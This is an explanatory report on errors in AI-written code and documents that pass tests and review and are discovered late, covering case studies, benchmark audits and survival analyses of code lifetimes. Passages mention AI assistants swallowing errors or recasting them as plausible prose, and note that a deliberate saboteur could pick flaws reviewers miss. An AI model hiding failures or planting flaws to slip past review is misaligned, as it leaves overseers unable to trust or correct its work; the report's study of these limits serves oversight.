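# Errors in AI-generated work that are discovered late, and what they do to oversight

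## What is a delayed-discovery failure?

A delayed-discovery failure is an error that gets through the checks people run before accepting a piece of work, and that someone recognises only once the work is in use. This report covers such errors in the code, data analyses, documents and configurations (the settings that control how software runs) that AI systems produce. Human work contains them too, and software engineers studied them long before AI wrote any code. The delay matters because an organisation treats the faulty work as correct for weeks or months, while people build on it and use it to judge the AI system, the reviewer and the tests.

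A small example comes from librealsense, the software library for Intel's RealSense depth cameras. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, tidied a script that tests how many frames per second a camera delivers. It replaced the number of seconds to wait while a device starts up with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`. Programmers often do this to show what a number is for, but Copilot never defined the constant. The script is written in Python, which looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the script ran normally until that line and then stopped with an error. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) report in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, a study of what becomes of AI-written code in public projects, that over three weeks passed before a human maintainer added the missing line, which set the constant to 3.

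### How work gets accepted

Software teams keep their code in a shared repository that records every change. To propose a change, a person submits a pull request, which usually triggers some automatic checks. A test is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so a pass shows that the code is right for that input. Other tools scan the code for known bad patterns without running it. These scans flag undefined names, so a simple check could have caught the librealsense error. In code review, a colleague reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. The change is accepted when it is merged, meaning it becomes part of the shared version.

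A coding agent is an AI system that carries out many of these steps itself. Given a task in ordinary language, it edits files, runs the tests and submits the pull request, sometimes with no human involved until the review. Documents and analyses go through a less formal process, in which an editor signs off, a manager forwards the spreadsheet, or an administrator switches on the new settings.

These are all surface checks, meaning they cover only part of how the work behaves in use. A complete check would have to reproduce every input and circumstance the work will ever encounter, so this limit is not a fault in them.

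### Six moments in the life of an error

| Moment | What happens | In the librealsense case |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A person or an AI system makes the error | Copilot writes a name without a definition |
| Acceptance | The work passes its checks and goes into use | The change enters the shared code |
| First harm | The error first produces a wrong result | The script stops with an error, date unknown |
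| Notice | Somebody recognises that the work is wrong | Date unknown |
| Tracing | Somebody finds the flaw responsible | Date unknown |
| Repair | Somebody corrects it | A maintainer adds the definition, over three weeks after the introduction |

The order can vary. A careful reader may notice an error before it has harmed anyone, and when an error message names the undefined constant, noticing the error and tracing it are almost the same event. In other cases tracing is slow. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,946 repaired bugs in the Linux operating system and found that 10.3% of the repairs were outside the directory where the crash had occurred. One crash occurred in code that reads the options for attaching a disk, but the flaw was in the security layer, two subsystems away.

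Detection latency is the time from acceptance to notice. Few studies measure it, for a practical reason: a repository puts a date on every change, including the one that repairs an error, but nobody has to record the day on which a person first saw that something was off. What most studies report is time to repair, which contains the latency and more besides:

time from acceptance to repair = detection latency + time to trace + time to correct

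None of the terms on the right can be negative, so time to repair is an upper limit on detection latency. In the librealsense case, the latency may have been much shorter than that limit. The maintainer's note on the repair mentions a weekly automated run. Someone may have seen that run fail within days, with the repair following two weeks later, or nobody may have looked at the results until the third week. The repository would show the same two dates either way.

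How loose the limit is depends on the setting. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, studied bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds generated inputs to open-source programs until something crashes. The median bug had existed for 324 days, and the median repair came 2 days after detection, so time to repair there is nearly all latency. For the Linux bugs, Bai and colleagues start their clock at the crash, when the bug has in effect already been noticed. The median repair still took 33 days, or 55 when the flaw lay outside the crashing directory, and none of that time was latency. For an AI assistant in continuous use, Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, puts time to detect at ten to a hundred times the time to repair, though part of that gap arises because Wu collected only incidents that had stayed silent for a while. I would not expect any single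 conversion factor to turn repair times into latencies across settings.

The limit also fails outright when the starting date is wrong or when an error disappears before anybody notices it. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) defines a fault's lifetime as the time from introduction to fix. The true introduction dates were unknown, so it uses a version in which the fault could still be reproduced, which makes lifetimes come out too short. Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved if someone deletes or rewrites the file that contained it. If no one had detected the error by then, its recorded lifetime doesn't limit how long detection would have taken.

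### Fault, activation, failure

Engineers who work on dependable systems have a more exact vocabulary for the early part of this timeline. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call the flaw a fault. A failure is the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. Between the two comes activation, the arrival of some input or condition that makes the flaw take effect, and until then the fault is dormant. In librealsense the fault was the missing definition, running the script as far as the faulty line activated it, and the failure was the script stopping. (Avižienis and colleagues reserve the word "error" for a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. Everyday usage, which the definitions above follow, calls the flaw itself an error.)

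An error can stay hidden in two ways, and the first is dormancy. If a team accepts a flawed year-end accounting routine in January, the flaw does nothing until December, and watching the system in between will not reveal it. Avižienis and colleagues note that dormancy varies considerably with the fault and with how people use the system, and that most faults left in large, complex software depend on rare combinations of circumstances.

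A fault may also be active from the first day while its failures go unsignalled, their term for failures that no mechanism detects and reports. For example, an analysis that converts sales figures at last year's exchange rate is wrong the first time anyone runs it, but it can print a plausible total every week for a year. Running an analysis more often would shorten a period of dormancy, but it wouldn't reveal this error, because somebody has to compare the total with the correct one. Wu's procedure for writing up incidents asks for the trigger that set the failure off, the amplifier that spread it, and the concealer, which is whatever was missing that would have let a person see it. Wu argues that reports on failures of AI agents should always record how long the failure was silent and who finally noticed.

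The nearest established term for a delayed-discovery failure is "residual" or post-release defect. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) use it for defects that escape testing and show up in operation. They collected about 7,000 of these from open-source projects, and they criticize earlier research for mostly examining bugs that testing already catches, which leads toolmakers to tune their tools to those bugs. The overlap with delayed-discovery failures is large but not complete, because a defect is residual only if it shows up after release to end users. If a team merges a change in March and releases it in June, an error that a colleague finds in May has gone unnoticed for two months but isn't residual.

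### Three things it is not

Some errors are obvious at once, such as a program that will not start or a chart that comes out blank. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested how much this visibility matters by giving AI agents tools that sometimes failed. When the failure was loud (a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter), the agents treated the result as a problem in about 91% of trials. When the tool silently returned corrupted data, they did so in 58.8%. That figure somewhat overstates their ability to detect corruption, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked properly. The experiment covers what an agent notices within a single task, not what a team notices over six months, but the same distinction between loud and quiet failures applies. No minimum delay separates late discovery from quick discovery. An error discovered an hour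 after merging has a latency of one hour, and longer latencies cause more trouble.

Poor style differs from a delayed-discovery failure because it need not ever produce a wrong result. Programmers call code that is harder to read or maintain than it should be a "code smell". Liu and colleagues distinguish smells from correctness issues, which can make a program fail, and the undefined constant is a correctness issue. In Stirling-PDF, a tool for editing documents, Claude left behind an unused variable. A maintainer removed it the next day, but it would not have harmed users even if it had stayed for ten years. The distinction is not always so clear. In ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program, Claude Code wrote code that catches any error in loading a data file and continues without reporting it. Liu and colleagues class that as a smell, but if the file is ever damaged, the same code turns a failure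 that someone would have seen into an unsignalled one.

Deliberate deception can produce the same timeline, since a trapdoor that a saboteur plants in a program also passes review and lies dormant. Avižienis and colleagues separate malicious faults from nonmalicious ones, and divide the nonmalicious ones into mistakes, which the maker is unaware of, and deliberate decisions that turn out badly. They had human developers in mind, and it is debatable what intent would mean for a coding assistant, but forgetting a definition requires no intent. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a saboteur would choose the flaws that reviewers are worst at finding, so evidence about unintended errors may be a poor guide to how well review would catch intended ones.

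### Two hard cases

An error that nobody ever notices is not a delayed-discovery failure, because the definition requires that someone eventually recognise it. It remains a hidden defect, which is an error in accepted work that nobody has yet recognised. Some hidden defects are harmless. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the wrong part of a system's state may never be needed, or something may overwrite it in time. Other hidden defects cause harm that people attribute to something else.

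Latency data are censored when observation stops before an error is discovered. If an error is still undiscovered after a year of observation, its latency is known only to be at least a year. A collection of discovered failures automatically leaves out such errors, so its average latency is too short. Wu concedes that the data on the AI assistant omit any failures that were still silent when the study ended.

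The other hard case is work that was right when it was accepted but became wrong later, for example because an outside library changed its behaviour or a tax rate went up. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, call such bugs extrinsic, and call bugs intrinsic if an identifiable change to the code introduced them. They manually reviewed 1,880 reports from OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, and classed 11.3% as extrinsic. Another 29.1% did not describe bugs, so about 16% of the real bugs were extrinsic. *InEx-Bug* (2026), which extends the distinction to a large collection of JavaScript packages, cites a range of 9–21% for OpenStack.

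Extrinsic bugs fall outside the definition, since there was no error for the reviewer to miss on the day of the review. Counting them would blame review for later changes and overstate how long the errors went undiscovered. They are hard to exclude in practice, because the usual automatic method for dating a bug assumes that whoever last changed the repaired lines introduced it, which is wrong for extrinsic bugs. Keller and colleagues dated their bugs with a tool built on this method, so some of those 324 days may include time when the code was still correct. Other cases are open to reasonable disagreement. If an AI system writes code that relies on a library feature already marked for removal, the code works on the day of the merge and breaks on a date that anyone could have looked up. I would call that an error at acceptance, but it would not count as one under a strict reading of "worked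 when accepted".

### A team with 1,000 changes a month

As an illustration, an invented team accepts 1,000 AI-written changes every month. The figures in this example are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from any study. Of the 1,000 changes, 5% are defective, so 50 contain an error that got past the tests and the reviewer, and 950 are fine. Nobody on the team can tell which are defective on the day of the merge. The monthly volume and the share of defective changes stay constant. A defect stays hidden for an average of six months, measured from the merge until somebody recognises it and not including repair time. Individual delays vary, so one defect may be discovered on its second day and another after two years.

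## How does wrong work get past tests and reviewers?

The 50 defective changes that the hypothetical team merges each month all passed the tests and human review. This can happen even when everyone is careful, because surface checks can miss several kinds of error.

### A fee that is correct until 2028

An invented case is small enough to follow completely. In 2026 a company asks a coding agent for a function that charges a yearly fee by the day. Under the contract, a full year costs 3,660. The agent writes three lines of Python:

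```python
def charge(yearly_fee, start, end):
    days = (end - start).days + 1
    return round(yearly_fee / 365 * days, 2)
```

Suppose an AI agent writes a function that divides an annual amount by 365 to get a daily rate, then multiplies that rate by the number of days in a period, including the first and the last. The agent also writes the tests, which pass because they use only 2026 dates, and 2026 has 365 days. In 2028, a leap year, an annual amount of 3,660 should give a daily rate of 3,660 / 366 = 10.00, but the function still divides by 365 and gets about 10.0274. Over the full year, it returns 3,670.03 instead of 3,660.

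| Period | Days | Billed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 31 | 310.85 | 310.85 |
| All of 2026 | 365 | 3,660.00 | 3,660.00 |
| January 2028 | 31 | 310.85 | 310.00 |
| All of 2028 | 366 | 3,670.03 | 3,660.00 |

Customers who pay monthly are unlikely to notice. The January 2028 bill is 0.85 too high, but it is the same as the January 2027 bill, so it looks right to anyone who compares the two. The error becomes clear only when someone adds up the whole year, at least two years after the merge.

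The usual checks don't catch the bug. A coverage report, which gives the share of the function's lines that the tests run, shows 100%. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) makes the general point that coverage measured on buggy code does not necessarily show whether the tests will find the bug. A scanner might flag the bare number 365, but giving the number a name would clear the warning. The reviewer sees three tidy lines, passing tests and a familiar number. Some loan contracts do divide by 365 in every year, under a convention known as Actual/365 Fixed, so a reviewer from finance might even think the choice was deliberate.

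A single test covering the whole of 2028 would have caught the error. So would a test, run for 2026 to 2030, of the contract's rule that every full year costs the yearly fee. Both are easy to write, but somebody has to think of leap years while writing the tests, and an author who had thought of them would not have written 365.

### A catalogue of 87 faults

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) is the widest collection of real cases, with developers' complaints about AI-written code sorted into 87 types. Its sources were 914 code changes whose messages seemed to blame an AI tool for a fault (230 did), 299 conversations between developers and ChatGPT, and interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools. Code that does the wrong thing makes up 38.8% of the instances. About a quarter are errors such as broken syntax or calls to nonexistent functions, many of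 which a compiler or type checker reports at once.

The catalogue is more reliable on what goes wrong than on how often, because it includes a fault only if a developer noticed it and wrote about it. In the conversations, that usually happened before the code was merged. The two written sources can still be compared. Unsuitable algorithms account for roughly 12% of the faulty exchanges in the conversations but only 3% of the repairs in the code histories. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. Missing edge cases, such as an empty list that the code does not expect, account for between 5% and 6% in both. If that comparison is fair, developers filter out the errors they can see in the design but not the narrow ones.

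### What the tests miss

The simplest way for wrong work to pass tests is for the test suite to have too few cases. Django, a Python framework for building websites, can supply a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program through an environment variable, which Python requires to be text. If a developer sets the password as the number 123456, the code must first convert it to text. The project's own test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI-written patches that lacked the conversion passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this case, and its measurements of weak tests appear below.

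Adding cases does not help if the tests repeat the mistake in the code. A model that assumes a 365-day year can write a test for the leap year 2028 and enter 3,670.03 as the right answer. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models solve programming exercises, kept faulty solutions, and had the models write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone exposed 25% of the faults, while tests that it wrote after the faulty code exposed about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. The researchers chose the fault that was hardest to expose in each exercise, so both figures are probably low for ordinary faults, and the gap between them is more useful than either figure.

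Other studies also found that tests written by models often miss bugs. When models received buggy code in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests they wrote failed on the bug and passed on the corrected version. Many passed on the buggy code and failed on the corrected version, so they would reject the fix. The 2.98% is not comparable with the 14% because it is a share of tests, and a single good test can expose a fault. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models had inputs known to trigger the fault and a description of the correct behaviour, but their test suites still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

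Coding agents also use such tests to choose among their own patches. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran the project's hidden tests on patches that had passed model-written tests. Of the patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of 229 (21.8%) failed, as did 58 of 176 (33.0%) from GPT-4o. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the models then revised their patches against the model-written tests, more patches passed, but the share that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35.9% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

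### What the code hides

Programmers say that code "swallows" an error when it carries on after a failure without reporting it, as in the ArchiveBox example. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that writes a warning to a log when it fails to save data, but then returns the status "ok", as it does after a success. The function passes a test that uses a working database, and it also passes one that simulates a broken database and checks only that the program keeps running. People discover the loss when they look for the data. An AI assistant can also swallow a system error in prose, by turning it into a plausible sentence.

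Parris built a scanner for such patterns and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written ones, matched by language and size. It found 0.435 severe findings per AI file and 0.242 per human file, with the largest gap in error handling. However, some of the flagged patterns are harmless or intended, Parris both proposed the theory and wrote the scanner, and an earlier pilot found practically no difference for Python (0.11 against 0.12). Parris suspects that training is responsible, because people who rate a model's output penalize a crash more than a wrong result. The paper leaves the test of this hypothesis, comparing models before and after such training, to future work.

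### What the reader misses

Some errors are visible only to a person who knows a particular convention, such as how a software library numbers the keys on a keyboard. In one of the conversations that Tufano and colleagues read, ChatGPT wrote code to detect the Caps Lock key by its usual code number, 20, but in the library that the program used, 20 is the letter T.

The error in one patch from the *SWE-ABS* collection is even harder to spot by reading the code. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. Because this creates a new record, the button should require only permission to add records. An agent's patch also required permission to change them. To a reader who doesn't know Django's permission scheme, the extra condition looks like a precaution. The original tests passed because they never included an account that could add records but not change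 them.

Omissions are hard to catch for a different reason. A reviewer reads the lines that are there and can miss what isn't. Tufano and colleagues count 50 instances of code that lacked something the developer had asked for. In one, a developer asked ChatGPT to extend a program, and the new version lacked the "Yield" methods that ChatGPT had correctly added at an earlier request. The developer noticed only because they remembered that request. The extreme case is the empty patch, a category in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) for cases where the model was asked for a change and made none. An empty patch passes every test that the old code passed.

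Fluent presentation makes errors harder to catch because readers take it as a sign of competence. GitHub Copilot once updated a script to a newer version of OpenSSL, an encryption library. It changed the version number correctly but invented the new checksum, a long string that the script uses to verify the download. The invented checksum looked like any other, so even careful reading could not have revealed the problem. Running the script would have revealed it, because the script would have rejected the download. In interviews by Tufano and colleagues, 19 of 20 interviewees said that AI tools produce valid-looking code with subtle bugs that are hard to spot by inspection. The interviews recorded people's experiences and did not measure whether polish makes reviewers miss a larger share of errors.

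AI-generated work can run without an error message and still be wrong. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) examined models that translate problems from ordinary language into formal language for a solver. For logic problems, most wrong translations ran and gave a wrong answer. For planning problems, none of the two hosted models' failures produced an error message. Constraint problems, such as timetables, failed visibly more often, but 39.1% of all failures on them still produced a result.

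### How often is passing work wrong?

The largest measurement uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. An agent's patch counts as resolving an issue if it passes the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, and 2,184 of them (19.78%) failed. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

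GPT-5 wrote the stronger tests in two stages. In the first, it reads the issue, the official fix and the existing tests, and writes additional tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the official fix, and adds tests for affected lines that no test has run yet. In the second stage, it looks for gaps in the tests by writing deliberately wrong variants of the official fix, called mutants, that still pass every test. Three models vote on whether each mutant really behaves differently from the official fix. For each mutant they judge to be different, GPT-5 writes a test that the official fix passes and the mutant fails.

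The fee function shows why the second stage is necessary. Every line of it already runs, so a search for unexecuted lines finds nothing. But if the official version uses the true number of days in the year, a mutant that puts 365 back passes all the 2026 tests, and only a leap-year test can distinguish the two. In the study, the initial extra tests exposed wrong patches on 190 of the 500 issues, the search for unexecuted lines raised that to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found wrong logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. Only one had the classic error of counting one too many or too few.

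The main objection is that tests derived from the official fix may require more than the issue asks. In pytest, a testing tool, one issue was a crash when displaying a certain kind of data. The official fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit, so it would have rejected good repairs. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 issues, found such tests in 53, and corrected them before calculating the 19.78%. Leaving out those 53 issues still gives 1,683 rejections, about 15%. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that it counts issues with a bad test, not correct patches that a test rejected. It therefore can't be used to work out how many of the 2,184 rejections were mistaken.

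A later check suggests that the number is considerable. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) re-examined 90 Django patches to get reliable labels for testing AI reviewers. The stronger tests had rejected 60 of them. Eight of those 60 turned out to be correct, and 3 of the 30 accepted patches turned out to be wrong because they mishandled an input that even the stronger tests didn't cover. That left 55 wrong patches, but for 32 of them, an AI model judged that the issue may not require what the failing test checks. Counting only the other 23 would bring the 19.78% down to around 7%. This estimate is crude because the sample comes from one project and contains one patch per issue.

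Another audit, which Wu and colleagues summarise, found a failure rate close to the lower figure without using tests derived from the official fix. Of 877 passing patches from three agents, 68 (7.8%) failed when the auditors ran all of the project's own tests instead of the benchmark's selection. Using a second method, the auditors flagged 260 patches that behaved differently from the official fix on some generated input. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. So many cases can't be settled from the issue's wording that an exact rate is probably not available. A range of 7% to 20% is reasonable for these agents on this benchmark.

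These patches only had to pass tests, and no human reviewer had approved them, so the range does not apply to merged work. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied 1,210 bug fixes that coding agents had written and Python projects had merged. They ran SonarQube, a widely used code scanner, before and after each merge. By the counts in their tables, 190 of the fixes (15.7%) introduced at least one new warning. Of the 1,190 new warnings, 1,059 concerned style and maintainability, 83 marked security-sensitive code for a closer look, and 48 were bugs. Nearly half of those bugs were calls with the wrong number of arguments, which a scan before the merge would also have flagged.

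The 15.7% is not a rate of wrong fixes, because most of the warnings will never produce a wrong result, and 233 of them came from a single pull request. A scanner would also miss the error in the fee function. Cynthia and colleagues had no matching sample of human fixes, so we can't tell from their figures whether agents do worse than people.

### Do newer models fail more quietly?

People often say that they do, and *SWE-ABS* allows a partial test of this claim because it also reports results from the stronger tests for 29 models that all worked in the same simple setup. The table below converts the published percentages for an older and a newer model into numbers of issues out of 500.

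| | GPT-4o (November 2024) | Claude 4.5 Opus (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the original tests | 384 | 128 |
| Passes the original tests, fails the stronger ones | 32 | 82 |
| Passes both | 84 | 290 |
| Wrong share of passing patches | 28% | 22% |
| Share of all failures that passed the original tests | 8% | 39% |

The original tests are much less likely to catch the newer model's wrong patches than the older model's, but the newer model's passing patches are somewhat more likely to be right. A team that merged every passing patch would get fewer defects per merged change from the newer model, but more than twice as many defects in total, because so many more of its patches pass. Across all 29 models, the share of passing patches that are wrong ranges from 21% to 34%, and it is 23% or lower for each of the four highest-scoring models.

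Part of the rise from 8% to 39% may come from the method. A test that requires too much can produce an apparent quiet failure only in a patch that passed the original tests, so even a model that resolved every issue perfectly would have some. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* provides another hint. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to write more tests that confirm a bug when they started from buggy code. They also wrote more useful tests when they started from correct code, which is consistent with these models following their input more closely.

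The claim that the models released in late 2026 fail more quietly is an extrapolation from a 2025 pattern. Yu and colleagues stopped collecting patches on 31 December 2025. Shen and colleagues recounted the published verdicts for a larger group of 39 agents and got a similar overall rejection rate, 18.6%, but neither figure covers patches from the late-2026 models. Parris compares AI code with human code, so that comparison can't show whether newer models fail more quietly than older ones.

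## How long do errors in AI-written code last?

When a study of code lifetimes ends, most of the code it followed is still in place, so its full lifetime is unknown. Several of the main studies of AI-written code use survival analysis, a set of methods best known from medical trials, to learn from this code as well as from code whose full lifetime is known.

### Five lines of code

In an invented example, a study tracks five lines of code, two written by a coding agent and three by human programmers. The lines entered the code base at different times, but the study ends on the same date for all of them, so it tracks some for longer than others.

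| Line | Author | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agent | Changed on its 10th day |
| B | Human | Still unchanged when the study ended, on its 20th day |
| C | Human | Changed on its 30th day |
| D | Agent | Changed on its 60th day |
| E | Human | Still unchanged when the study ended, on its 90th day |

Lines B and E are censored, meaning we know only that they lasted at least 20 and 90 days. Leaving them out gives an average of 33 days for the other three, which is too short because long-lived lines are the most likely to be censored. Counting both as permanent gives a survival rate of 40%, but 20 days is too little history to treat B as permanent.

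The Kaplan-Meier curve counts each line for as long as the study followed it. It starts at 100% and drops only on days when a line changes. On day 10, four of five lines survive, so the curve drops to 80%. On day 20, line B leaves the study, so the curve stays level but only three lines remain. On day 30, two of those three survive, so the curve drops to two-thirds of 80%, or 53%. On day 60, one of the last two survives, so the curve halves to 27%. When d of the n remaining lines change on a day, the curve drops to 1 − d/n times its previous value. The median lifetime is the first day the curve is at or below 50%, which here is day 60.

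The method assumes that B would have fared like the others if the study had continued. This assumption is reasonable when lines drop out only because the study ended, but less so if recent lines differ from old ones, for example because a newer model wrote them.

To compare how long two groups of lines last, researchers usually estimate a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that someone changes a still-unchanged line on a given day. If programmers change 10 of every 10,000 unchanged human-written lines on some day, and 15 of every 10,000 unchanged agent-written lines, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 would mean that agent-written lines last longer.

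Cox regression, the standard method, assumes that this ratio stays constant, although the hazard itself can rise and fall. It uses only the days on which a line changed. If the ratio is r, any agent line is r times as likely as any human line to be the one that changes. On day 10, two agent lines and three human lines are still unchanged, so the chance that line A is the one that changes is r/(2r + 3). On day 30, agent line D and human lines C and E remain, and the chance that C is the one that changes is 1/(r + 2). On day 60, the chance that D changes rather than E is r/(r + 1). The estimate is the value of r that maximizes the product of these three chances, about 2.9.

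Five lines are too few to support a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, runs from about 0.3 to 33. The result is not statistically significant because that range includes 1, which would mean no difference. The same calculation works for any event that ends the wait. For AI-written code, researchers have used any edit to a line, a bug fix, or a later pull request that repairs an earlier one.

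### What becomes of scanner warnings

Liu and colleagues, who reported the librealsense case, tracked warnings from code scanners. They collected 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public repositories, all carrying an explicit trace of one of five AI assistants. They scanned each affected file before and after the commit, and counted a warning as introduced if it appeared only afterwards and on a line that the commit had changed. Of the 484,366 warnings introduced, 89.3% were for code smells, 6.0% for correctness issues and 4.7% for security issues. All of them came from 9.1% of the commits, which introduced more than 17 warnings each on average.

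Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7% were still there.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues still present doesn't fall with age, although it would if projects cleared them at a steady rate. Perhaps projects do most of their clearing within weeks, and the issues they miss then remain. The table can't establish this because it shows four different sets of issues at one point in time, whereas a Kaplan-Meier curve would follow one set. Deleting a few files could also shift the figures for a whole row, since a single commit can introduce dozens of issues.

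An issue's measured lifetime also starts at the commit, which may come before the project accepts the code. In ArchiveBox, the code that swallowed errors disappeared within hours, in a commit that responded to an AI reviewer's comments, which looks like ordinary review rather than late discovery. The search for AI commits also covered every branch of each repository, including side branches that projects may never have merged, and an issue on an abandoned branch would count as gone.

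Most of these scanner warnings concern style, and a warning does not mean that the code has failed. When two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand, about 86% were real issues of any kind. The labels "still present" and "gone" were right in about 85% of cases. An issue can also remain in the code after someone has noticed it. In December 2024 Devin, a coding agent that works largely on its own, added a web request without a time limit to a search tool, so the program could wait forever if the server did not respond. The request was still there in the latest version that Liu and colleagues examined. A maintainer may have seen the warning and decided that the risk was small, in which case it is a known issue rather than a hidden defect.

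The 28,931 correctness issues matter more here. One of them was in Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting text from websites. Devin changed a Firecrawl function to pass on a value called `cache`, which didn't exist, so every call to the function failed. The maintainer removed the faulty argument in a commit 42 days later. The title of that commit refers to an error on import, a different symptom, so the maintainer may have found this bug while fixing something else. It is not known whether any users ran into the bug before then.

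In the same data, AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which would make a "human" sample unreliable. Without that comparison, readers can't tell from the 22.7% figure whether AI-written code is unusual.

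### Do agents' lines need more bug fixes?

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared code written by AI agents with code written by people, though they concede that some of the human code probably had help from AI. They followed the lines that each group added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line that was later changed or deleted, they identified the commit that did it and classified that commit's purpose.

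A Cox model that compared lines only within the same project showed no significant overall difference in survival between agent and human lines, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 and an interval from 0.85 to 1.45. In the raw data, 75.8% of agent lines survived to the end, against 65.6% of human lines. Those percentages don't account for agent lines being younger on average, which gave them less time to change, or for the large differences in how fast projects rewrite code.

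The reasons for the changes differed. Compared with human lines, agent lines had a hazard ratio of 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12) for corrective changes, which are bug fixes, security fixes and reverts. The difference came mainly from bug fixes, which had touched 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines by 180 days after the merge. Formatting-only commits touched agent lines about half as often as human lines, which helps explain why the totals were so similar.

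The gap in corrective changes between agents' code and human code opened in the first weeks, and after that the two curves ran roughly parallel. This suggests that agents make more of the errors that people find early. If agents' errors typically stayed hidden longer than human ones, the gap would probably keep widening, though a year is a short time to observe this.

Counting the lines that bug fixes change gives only a rough estimate of how many lines were wrong. In librealsense, the fix added the missing definition elsewhere in the file and left the faulty line unchanged, so this measure would count that line as a survivor even though its error was gone. Other fixes rewrite several correct lines around the wrong one. The true share of wrong lines could therefore be above or below 4.0%.

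Xia and Miller also tested whether six project traits were associated with how often agent code changes compared with human code. They estimated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects. Only the share of pull requests merged without review had a significant association. The ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in that share.

This is weak evidence that review catches errors. The ratio covers changes of every kind, so it doesn't show that unreviewed agent code needs more bug fixes. Going from full review to none multiplies the ratio by somewhere between 1.01 and 3.04, an interval that only just excludes no effect. The six traits together account for 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller suggest that weak testing is also associated with a higher ratio, but in their table the projects that changed test files more often had a higher ratio,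 though this association wasn't significant. They also found that corrective work tends to rise in the month after a project's share of agent code rises, but this concerns how errors accumulate more than how long they last.

### Follow-up fixes and reverts

Whole pull requests are closer than single lines to what a reviewer accepts. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took merged pull requests from popular projects and searched the next 30 days for later pull requests that repaired them. A filter first selected those that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, then judged whether each candidate corrected the earlier change. A human annotator checked 60 of its positive verdicts and agreed with 54.

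Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix, meaning a later "fix" in the same file, but only 4.5% had a verified one. Counting every candidate as a correction would have overstated the number of corrected pull requests about fivefold.

In the period covered by both kinds of data, 3.68% of agent pull requests (74 of 2,012) needed a verified fix, against 2.34% of human ones (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Because fixes were rare, this means agent changes were about 1.6 times as likely to need one. The gap between the overall rates, about 1.3 percentage points, happens to match the one Xia and Miller found for lines of code, although the two studies count different things.

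Half of the fixes recorded in the 30-day window came in the first week. The share is that high partly because the window excludes fixes made later. It would have included the librealsense repair, which came after a little over three weeks, but not the Firecrawl repair.

When a change goes badly enough, the project may undo it, which programmers call a revert. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for reverts within 90 days of merging. Projects reverted 11.5% of human pull requests, compared with 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

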